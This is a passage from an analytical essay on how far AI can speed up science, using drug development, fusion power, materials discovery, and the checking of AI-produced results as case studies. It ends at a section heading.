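The history of drug research casts doubt on the view that better tools drive most medical progress. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug had doubled roughly every nine years since 1950, a total increase of about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) with "Moore" spelled backwards. One widely used estimate now puts the cost at $2.6 billion per drug, including failures. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of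 sequencing a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude over part of the same period.

Some of the decline occurred because a new drug has to improve on the drugs patients already have, which gets harder as medicine gets better. That part isn't evidence against better tools. In 2020 Scannell and others also reported that output per dollar had stopped falling around 2010, and partly credited better genetic evidence about which targets matter. This gives Amodei some support, although sequencing took a long time to produce this benefit.

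Scannell and Jim Bosley proposed a deeper explanation in 2016. Companies choose drugs by testing them in laboratory models of disease, such as cell cultures or mice, but many of these models predict poorly what will happen in patients. Cheaper testing with a poor model mostly helps companies find drugs that work in the model.

A small calculation shows why this matters so much. Suppose a company scores N candidates in a laboratory model and takes the highest scorer into trials. Let r be the correlation between the scores and the drugs' real effects in patients. If both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of the chosen drug, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

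r × m(N)

where m(N) is how far the best of N random draws typically lies above the average. For 1,000 candidates m is 3.24, and for 100,000 it is 4.39. With a poor model, say r = 0.3, testing 100 times as many candidates raises the expected quality from 0.97 to 1.32. Keeping to 1,000 candidates and improving the model to r = 0.4 raises it to 1.30. A modest improvement in the model is therefore worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of candidates.

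AI that designs molecules mainly increases N. To raise r, it would have to predict how a whole human body responds, and the data for that are scarce. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) points to cell data that are sometimes too thin and usually too messy as the problem. It quotes Derek Lowe, who writes about drug research, as doubting that anyone knows whether the data can be cleaned up. AlphaFold could learn from 50 years of protein structures, but there is no comparable archive of how thousands of different molecules affected patients, and trials produce such data slowly.

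A much more capable AI could make the largest difference in medicine by raising the share of drugs that pass their trials. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 90 per cent would increase the number of drugs that get through all three phases from about 6 in 100 to about 8. Doubling the Phase 2 rate alone would increase it to about 13. Each trial would still take as long, but companies would run far fewer trials of drugs that fail.

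### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

The FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI as of October 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, and the FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027. Nimbus Therapeutics, the US company that found the compound, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But Nimbus's head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug" for a molecule the company identified in 2020.

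In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients, against 14 per cent for Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb drug that blocks the same protein. Sotyktu went on sale in 2022, so researchers already had strong evidence that blocking this protein helps. The result is evidence that computation can produce a better molecule for a known target, but it is weak evidence on whether AI can find new targets, where the biology is riskier.

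Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a better test of that. It is being developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs, and generative AI both identified its target and designed the molecule. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on a placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small, and it was short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial.

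Rentosertib is also a real case of the worked example above. Discovery took 18 months instead of five or six years, and Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, though the early end of that range is unlikely because the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. On that schedule, testing and review would take more than nine years, and the whole programme about 11 years instead of 15. Making discovery more than three times as fast would therefore have made the programme about 1.4 times as fast.

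AI also contributed to a Phase 3 success. Moderna and Merck use it to choose targets in each patient's tumour for a personalised mRNA treatment, given with Merck's existing cancer drug Keytruda. The companies announced that the combination met its goals for survival without the cancer returning or spreading. Primack and Rychlewski regard this use of AI as decision-making for individual patients rather than drug development. That seems a little harsh, since the treatment depends on choosing the right targets, but the result doesn't show that AI can develop new drugs more quickly.

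Other candidates have failed, including a drug for the nerve disease ALS whose target Verge Genomics had identified with AI. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1 but may lose this advantage later. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. Ten molecules are too few to distinguish the Phase 2 result from the usual success rate of one in three.

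We would expect this pattern if AI has improved chemistry more than biology. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether the idea behind it was right. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, makes a related distinction between finding a ligand, a molecule that binds to a target, and finding a drug, which has to meet many more conditions. Primack and Rychlewski report that the review calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

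The record is still too short to settle the matter. Any drug now in Phase 3 began years ago, with much weaker AI than today's, and a molecule designed by a 2026 model could hardly have finished Phase 2 yet. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum) reports that Isomorphic, an AI drug company, raised $5 billion in 2026, so investors seem to expect better results. But *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares the industry to seven lanes of traffic feeding into a single toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota.

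### Which delays are biological?

Patients in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial take the drug or a placebo for one year, but the main results will come about three years after the trial starts. Much of the extra time goes to recruiting about 320 patients from 47 centres in China, or roughly seven per centre. GB-0895, an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI, is in two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The first patient reportedly received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

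In both programmes, recruitment takes about two years or more. Biology doesn't set the length of this delay, so a mission could shorten it by paying for more centres or for a permanent network of hospitals ready to start trials. AI could help find eligible patients. But Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor who spoke to Primack and Rychlewski, fears that it will handle easy jobs such as statistics and writing, but not the slow work of negotiating with hundreds of sites.

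Adding centres helps only while there are enough patients to enrol. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the supply of volunteers is limited, and that personalised treatments make the problem worse by dividing patients into smaller groups. AI will also produce more candidate treatments, which will compete for the same patients. If each candidate has an independent 6 per cent chance of success, a mission needs about 35 of them for a 90 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. About 25 would reach Phase 2, requiring 7,500 patients at 300 per candidate. Recruiting that many is feasible for diabetes but not for a disease that affects only a few thousand people.

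Rules cause some of the remaining delay, though it is hard to tell how much. The think tank IFP expects the FDA's "needlessly onerous approval process" to stall new drugs for years, and Amodei also thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary time. The FDA's review itself takes only 1.3 of the 10.5 years in BIO's averages, and for zasocitinib it should take about six months from the date the FDA accepted the application. Reformers could save more time in the trials, where rules govern monitoring, paperwork and the evidence a company must collect.

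Regulators can also accept earlier evidence. Under the FDA's accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease once the drug improves a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, and must confirm the benefit later. This can get treatments to patients years sooner, but the stand-in is often misleading, so patients also get some treatments without good evidence that they help. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of 46 such cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

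No reform or budget can remove the time a disease takes to respond to treatment. For psoriasis this is about 16 weeks, so a mission with plenty of patients and ready hospitals could plausibly finish its trials in a few years. Lung fibrosis takes closer to a year per trial. The full effect of a drug against ageing would take decades to appear. A blood test that predicted lifespan would help, but researchers would first have to check it against how long people live. They could do part of that quickly with blood samples frozen decades ago in older studies, but they would still need a trial to show that a drug that improves the test result also extends life.

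## Engineering goals: fusion power and new materials

Engineers need steel, magnets, fuel and a site to build a power station, and they may learn what is wrong with a design only after they have built it. These constraints test the supply premise differently from those in medicine, where researchers have to recruit patients and wait for side effects to appear.

Nuclear fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, which releases energy. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and heat them to more than 100 million °C. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles that cools as soon as it touches a wall. Some machines use lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it flies apart. Others hold the plasma in place with magnets, often in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak.

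### Energy, electricity and price

Fusion research has three goals: a reaction that yields more energy than it absorbs, a plant that delivers more electricity than it uses, and electricity at a competitive price.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser facility in California, achieved fusion ignition in December 2022. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports that the facility's best result came in April 2025, when the lasers delivered 2.08 megajoules to the target and fusion released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13.

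No magnetic fusion machine has reached a gain of 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a US company, expects its SPARC tokamak to be the first, and *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) gives the company's reasons. CFS designed SPARC for a gain above 10, which leaves plenty of margin. CFS says physicists who reviewed the early design doubted only that it could build the powerful magnets. It has now tested 13 of the main magnets, with almost identical results. In August, the company expected to start the machine within months.

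A gain of 4 is still very far from a power plant, because it ignores the electricity that the lasers use. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* puts this at about 422 megajoules for the 2022 experiment. A plant breaks even on electricity when

Q × a × b = 1

Q is the gain, a is the share of the input electricity that reaches the fuel, and b is the share of the fusion energy that the plant turns back into electricity. At NIF, a is about 0.5 per cent. If b were 40 per cent, Q would have to be about 500 to break even, more than 100 times the record gain. But NIF wasn't designed to save electricity. A 15 per cent efficient laser would need a Q of only about 17, and a tokamak with 40 per cent efficient heating would need about 6. Real plants would need a higher Q because they also have to run pumps and cooling systems.

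Nobody has yet produced net electricity from fusion. Helion, the company with the earliest target date, had promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year on its website, and that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. Helion has also changed the goal of its prototype, Polaris, from net electricity to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which it could meet by producing far less electricity than the machine consumes.

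Two physicists published doubts about Helion's approach in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's nuclei probably can't stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it does so before the nuclei cool. Outsiders can't easily judge this reply because Helion publishes little, but the weaker goal for Polaris is a bad sign.

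Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could deliver net electricity by the late 2030s. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing, which puts a commercial reactor around mid-century.

The price of fusion power will depend heavily on how often a plant breaks down. Suppose a plant costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build, and its owners have to earn back 8 per cent of that each year. Construction alone then adds about $100 to the price of each megawatt-hour if the plant runs 90 per cent of the time, and about $180 if it runs half the time. Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, has warned that a failure inside the plasma chamber could require a full shutdown and months of repairs.

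### What AI does for fusion

In fusion, AI has been most successful at controlling plasma, which can become unstable within milliseconds. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a neural network in a simulator by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The network then adjusted 19 magnetic coils on a real tokamak 10,000 times a second. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used a similar method on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Their system predicted a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steered the plasma away from it. More recent work, some of it cited in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026), includes another demonstration on DIII-D. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes one on Britain's MAST Upgrade.

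With AI, simulation also takes much less computation. Turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, and a full simulation has to track particles in five dimensions, three for position and two for velocity. In *GyroSwin*, Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to imitate such simulations with about a thousandth of the computation. At that ratio, a day of computing becomes about a minute and a half. But a network trained on simulations reproduces their simplifications. For example, *AI-Accelerated Gyrokinetic Predictions of Turbulent Transport for Stellarator Design Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to stellarators, magnetic machines with twisted coils, and its simulations leave out fluctuations in the magnetic field.

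Designers can try far more options when each simulation takes little compute. At the National Ignition Facility, a language model called MADA was given a hand-drawn diagram of a fuel capsule and a request in plain English. It set up the physics simulation and ran thousands of variants to produce a new design.

These are real gains in the thinking part of the work, but progress at NIF also depends heavily on building and running the experiments. The April 2025 experiment released 8.6 megajoules, using a design that had released 5 megajoules some weeks earlier. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the increase to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

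Some problems in fusion seem to need mainly thought. Physicists have known since 1982 that a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better above a certain heating power, but they couldn't reliably predict that power. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss group has found a way to calculate it. Powerful AI might well have found this method sooner.

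### Delays set by physics

Deuterium–tritium fusion releases about 80 per cent of its energy as fast neutrons. Neutrons have no charge, so magnets can't hold them and they hit the reactor wall. There they knock atoms out of position and create helium, which can make metal brittle. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times each atom has been knocked out of position. The wall of a power plant might take ten or more displacements per atom a year.

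Ordinary nuclear reactors are imperfect for testing fusion wall materials, because their neutrons carry less energy than fusion neutrons and create much less helium in steel. Engineers are building a more suitable source, IFMIF-DONES, near Granada in Spain, but it won't start before the 2030s. If it delivers 15 displacements per atom a year and a part has to survive 60, one test takes four years. AI might design a better steel in an afternoon, but testing it would still take that long. A more powerful source would shorten the test, but only up to a point. Some of the damage in metals heals between hits, so damage that builds up too quickly can give misleading results.

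Fusion power also faces a shortage of tritium fuel. Half of any stock of tritium decays in 12.3 years, so almost none occurs naturally. Producing one gigawatt of fusion power for a year burns about 56 kilograms, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. Plants will have to breed tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. This leaves little room for losses, because each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons miss the lithium. To compensate, designers add beryllium or lead, which release extra neutrons when hit.

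TechSpot reports that tritium breeding has worked only under laboratory conditions. Britain is researching it through its LIBRTI programme, and *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026) announces that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is taking part. Helion plans to avoid needing a tritium supply by fusing deuterium with helium-3, but this requires a hotter plasma, which makes the physics harder.

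### Delays set by money and rules

Some faults appear only in operation, and fixing them depends largely on money. NIF had been running for more than 15 years when its staff found that debris was damaging the final optics in a new way. They lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton (2026), who directs NIF, writes in *National Ignition Facility Update* that the staff understand the damage and have shown that their solutions work, but blames late funding for the failure to deal with the risk in time. Repairs to the 32 worst-affected beamlines were due in 2026, and the other 160 will take a few more years.

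NIF also plans to raise its laser energy to 2.6 megajoules, which could yield more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy. Brunton describes the changes as modest, using existing designs and established suppliers. But even if the upgrade is funded, the laser won't operate until 2032, and better ideas can't shorten that six-year wait by much.

ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, shows how slow construction can be. Workers installed its first module in 2022, then removed it the next year because of faulty parts. More recently, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth of nine modules went in almost six months early. Xinhua reported in November that installing the seventh took 24 hours. It weighed nearly 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear and had about five centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two are due by mid-2027, after which workers have to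 weld the modules into a closed ring. ITER's 2024 schedule still puts the start of research in 2034 and the first use of deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039.

Licensing is a smaller obstacle for fusion than its link with nuclear power suggests, at least in the United States. The nuclear regulator treats fusion machines like particle accelerators instead of reactors (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*). Helion got its two radiation licences from Washington State's health department, but its date for full power has still slipped. Ordinary planning disputes could still delay projects, and IFP expects conservation groups to hold up new clean energy with repeated vetoes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets a goal of using AI to at least double the speed of conventional nuclear projects,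 including licensing.

Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. This funding lets more companies test different designs at once, which is useful when nobody knows which will work.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

New materials look like an easier case, since a laboratory can make a one-gram sample in a day. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which the company called equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

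GNoME generates candidate crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones, and the network then trains on the results. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that pass this test against previously known compounds, but only about 380,000 remain stable when its own predictions are added to the comparison. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

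The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the 380,000 compounds in 2024 and found scant evidence of any that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variations on known compounds. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements, such as promethium, that hardly any product could use. They also objected to the word "materials", because a material has a use and GNoME had predicted only that the compounds were stable.

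The critics are right that a stable crystal isn't necessarily useful. It may conduct badly, crumble or be toxic, and some very useful materials, such as diamond, aren't the most stable arrangement of their atoms. Their case on novelty is less complete, since they expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds that they hadn't found. DeepMind can fairly reply that such a list is a starting point for other searches, like its own search that identified 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries.

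Making all 380,000 would not even be absurdly slow. A-Lab, the disputed robot laboratory in California, attempted 58 compounds in 17 days. At that rate one laboratory would need about 300 years, but 300 laboratories would need one. (Many of the compounds would be much harder to make than A-Lab's powders.) So a well-funded mission could probably get through the first step. Several more follow:

1. Chemists make a pure sample and confirm its structure.
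2. They measure the property they want, along with others that could rule the compound out, such as toxicity.
3. Engineers turn it into a usable form, such as a wire, a film or a battery electrode.
4. They test whether it lasts under working conditions.
5. A manufacturer learns to produce it cheaply, with few defects, and persuades customers to change their designs.

The US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. Physicists discovered the family of ceramic superconductors used in SPARC's magnets in 1987, and CFS tested its first large magnet 34 years later, in 2021. The ceramic is brittle and carries large currents only if its crystals line up, so manufacturers had to learn to grow it as a very thin film on kilometres of metal tape.

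Engineers can shorten some durability tests with heat. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise, so testing a sample at a temperature 60 °C higher ages it 64 times as fast and fits 25 years of aging into about five months. This works only if the sample fails in the same way at both temperatures, which engineers have to check for each material.

### Can AI shorten the build-and-test cycle?

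An optimist can accept all these steps and still expect much faster progress. A project's length is roughly the number of rounds of building and testing multiplied by the length of each round. Better simulation reduces the number of rounds, and robots shorten each one. Going from five two-year rounds to two one-year rounds would cut a programme from ten years to two. This is a much better argument than the general point that AI makes thinking plentiful, because it deals directly with the slow steps.

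Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that automated laboratories have clearly shortened rounds of materials experiments for small samples, but it is less clear whether AI also reduces the number of rounds. In 2025, Microsoft's MatterGen generated a crystal to meet a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the sample measured 169, which is close for a first attempt. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

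Fusion has a longer record of predictions to judge. NIF's simulations suggested that it would reach ignition by 2012, but it didn't do so until 2022. In 2025 Brian Spears and colleagues described a better method, which used machine learning to combine simulations with results from earlier experiments. Before the 2022 experiment, this method had put the chance of ignition at more than 70 per cent. Simulation is evidently becoming more reliable, at least for small changes to a machine that has already produced a lot of data.

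There is much less evidence that AI or robots speed up the construction of large machines. ITER's crews have become faster, but at a task they had already done several times, and neither World Nuclear News nor Xinhua attributes the improvement to AI.

CFS is already relying on simulation to plan its next machine before testing the current one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant, before SPARC had run. The company raised another $1 billion in July (Proctor, 2026) and has applied for a grid connection in the 2030s (August, 2026). This head start could save years if SPARC's plasma behaves as the models predict. Otherwise, CFS will have to redesign a plant it has already started to plan and finance.

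## Choosing what to test and checking what comes out

A mission with plenty of furnaces, patients and instruments still has to decide which ideas to test and whether to believe the results. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything scientists do on a computer. He names four things that would stay scarce:

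- selection, or choosing which questions and proposals deserve attention;
- physical access to experiments and observations;
- validation, or working out which claims the evidence supports;
- decisions for which a person or institution takes responsibility.

He illustrates them with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations narrow these to 40, and the programme chooses six to make. The instrument schedule has room to measure only two, and that would still be true if the agents had proposed 100,000. Scientists then have to compare the measurements with calibration records and each sample's history before they can call either material a success.

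### Does AI make choosing and checking cheaper too?

DeBardeleben raises the objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. He replies that some tasks need more than reasoning. A model can't use a measurement nobody has made, and only an institution can give someone the authority to accept a risk.

This is true, but it shows only that physical access and responsible decisions stay scarce. Selection and validation stay scarce only where they depend on a new measurement or a judgement about what matters. People make the largest such judgement when they choose the mission's goal. Much of the remaining work is prediction, such as guessing which of 40 compositions will survive the heat, and AI could become very good at that.

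In one case, an AI system has already picked better drug candidates than an expert did. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates, and Google's AI co-scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the AI's picks blocked the scarring, while neither of his helped. But five drugs is a very small sample, and Google, which built the system, chose which case to publicise.

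Broader tests are less encouraging. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tested whether AI agents could propose mechanisms to explain a set of observations. The most accurate agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 23 points below the reference hypotheses on easy tasks and about 32 points below on hard ones. DeBardeleben also cites an experiment in which language models ranked hypotheses that scientists had already published, and even the best method was far from reliable. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the researchers who wrote 121,640 preprints to judge hypotheses that language models had drawn from puzzles in those papers. The study found that the models seldom rejected an idea, which is a serious fault in a tool meant to filter ideas.

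DeBardeleben points out that ranking proposals one at a time can also miss a mistaken assumption shared by all 40 compositions, even if each looks plausible. A second model may not catch the error, because it probably learned from the same papers. He recommends reserving some laboratory time for experiments that could prove the programme's assumptions wrong. In a search for superconductors, that might mean making a few compounds that current theory rules out.

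Responsible decisions can be fast. An ethics committee with good evidence could approve a trial in a day. The danger is that people approve things they haven't understood. DeBardeleben cites a warning from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that a fast stream of actions by AI agents can overload the people overseeing them, until review becomes routine approval.

So the supply premise has less to fear from selection, which better models should make easier, than from slow experiments.

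### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether testing is falling behind. It combines data from about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The table gives some of their other answers.

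| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 47% |
| Main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has shrunk | 25% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main constraint | 24% |
| Spend more than a tenth of the time saved on checking AI's output* | 89% |
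| Spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking AI's output* | 46% |

*Of those who save time with AI.

Checking takes a lot of time but doesn't cancel out the time saved. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still saves more than five hours overall.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while science speeds up. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that has ten good ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises those numbers to 100 ideas and ten tests, the backlog grows by 90 a month instead of two, but the laboratory runs a quarter more tests than before and has more ideas to choose from. More than 80 per cent of the scientists surveyed thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years. When asked about the main constraint, they most often named physical experiments and data collection,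 but about three-quarters named something else.

Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey recruited its scientists from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, and people are bad at this. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people are probably no better at judging their own speed.

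Nobody measured whether the untested hypotheses were any good. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that he suspects many are worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). If he is wrong and most are poor ideas, little is lost by leaving them untested.

### Could AI slow science?

Scientists also have to read and judge one another's results, and the volume is growing fast. arXiv is a free online archive where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

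On 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

Avasthi (2026) objects that, under the cap, how much enters the record depends on volunteer moderators' spare time instead of on how much science people do. She points out that someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days. Her complaint is fair for a very productive individual, but it matters less for a mission, because a consortium of 80 researchers could still submit 160 papers a month.

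Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* that the number of papers has grown exponentially for decades while scientific progress, by several measures, has not. They reason that if the production of papers isn't the bottleneck, producing more won't help and may do harm.

Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, ten of them important, and its researchers have time to read 50. If they can't tell in advance which papers matter, they will read about five of the important ones. If AI then doubles the output to 200 papers, 12 of them important, researchers who still read 50 will read only about three of the important ones, even though the field has produced more of them.

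There is some evidence for this effect. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans analysed citations among about 90 million papers and found that researchers in larger fields keep citing papers that are already famous, so new ones have more trouble becoming influential. AI may also push researchers towards the same topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics shrinks by about 5 per cent. Some of the difference in output is probably because productive scientists adopt new tools first. About half of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, although most also said it had broadened their research agendas.

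Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have some good replies. Measures of scientific progress are disputed, and the research by Fort and her co-authors described earlier finds that the returns to research are not falling. The example above also assumes that only people read the papers. An AI that could reliably pick out the 12 important ones would more than reverse the loss. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), also reports that 98 per cent of the scientists who answered its survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study recruited people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so this isn't strong evidence.

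The argument is most convincing for crowded fields where careers depend on publishing. *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes incentives that reward speed and volume, and reports that only 22 per cent of American researchers in a 2025 survey thought AI would improve the quality of their work. The argument is weaker for a mission, because its sponsor can ignore the number of papers and check whether the superconductor works. A mission could still lose time if its agents all pursue whatever is easiest to measure.

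### Is a problem solved if nobody understands the solution?

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will produce results without adding to human understanding. Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, share this concern. In their declaration of 11 September 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the 25 signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving a famous problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating such problems as a benchmark.

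Two months later, the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave them a clear example. Mathematicians usually value a proof of a famous conjecture partly for its new methods, which they can use on other problems. They can't yet do that with this proof because it has no readable version.

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, extend the point to other sciences. They define discovery as new explanatory understanding, so a model that predicts how tightly a drug binds to a protein, but not why, is a technical achievement and not necessarily a discovery. They describe a neural network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately, even though the forces it had learned were little like Newton's. A network that has only learned to continue planetary orbits can't explain the tides or help engineers plan a spacecraft's route, as Newton's law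 can.

A correct result is still enough for many purposes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and it relieved pain for more than 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it worked. An algorithm that multiplies matrices in fewer steps saves computing time whether or not its user knows why it works. Even an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful, because mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the hypothesis, and the proof would establish them all.

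Whether the problem is solved depends on the goal. If the goal is a working drug or a faster algorithm, people can test the result under the conditions in which they will use it. When they can't, they need to understand why it behaves as it does. Nobody can test a reactor wall for 30 years before building the reactor, so engineers have to use their knowledge of why the steel weakens to predict how it will behave later. If the goal is to learn why something is true, as it often is in mathematics, a proof nobody can follow leaves most of the work undone. Alex Davies, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions to ask next.

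### What a checker needs to see

Unlike a proof in Lean, most scientific results don't come with their own evidence. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In Ding's example, a modified antibody shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, but it may also have folded badly, or the cells may have produced too little of it. The checker needs separate measurements of folding and production to tell which.

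DeBardeleben wants reviewers to be able to trace each conclusion back to the evidence. They should be able to find the relevant measurement, rerun the analysis and see where a person or an AI made a judgement call. They also need to know the state of the instrument and the history of the sample. Leeman and colleagues were able to challenge A-Lab's claims about new materials because they could examine the X-ray patterns.

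Checkers also need to see the tests that failed. If AI agents test 1,000 false hypotheses against the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, about 50 will pass by chance. A reader who sees only one of those 50 cannot tell that it came from 1,000 attempts. DeBardeleben therefore recommends recording the agents' work from their first action, because reconstructing the record afterwards is unreliable.

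The check should also be independent of the system that produced the result, because models that agree may share an error. Ding cites BindCraft, which uses AlphaFold2 to help design proteins. When its developers screened designs with the closely related AlphaFold3, a substantial share of the predicted successes were false positives. A measurement by a different method, or in another laboratory, is much stronger evidence than agreement from a second model.

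No one can inspect everything this closely. According to figures DeBardeleben cites, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every human workday by mid-August 2026. He suggests that agents flag the decisions that need a person's attention. But this works only if an agent can recognise when it may be wrong, and Google DeepMind describes reliable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning as an unsolved problem.

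Reviewers can partly make up for this by also checking a random sample of the results that no agent has flagged. If they check 60 and find no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the unflagged results are wrong, even if there are 10,000 of them. That is enough assurance for deciding which compounds to make next, but not which drug to give to patients.

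## What past research missions show

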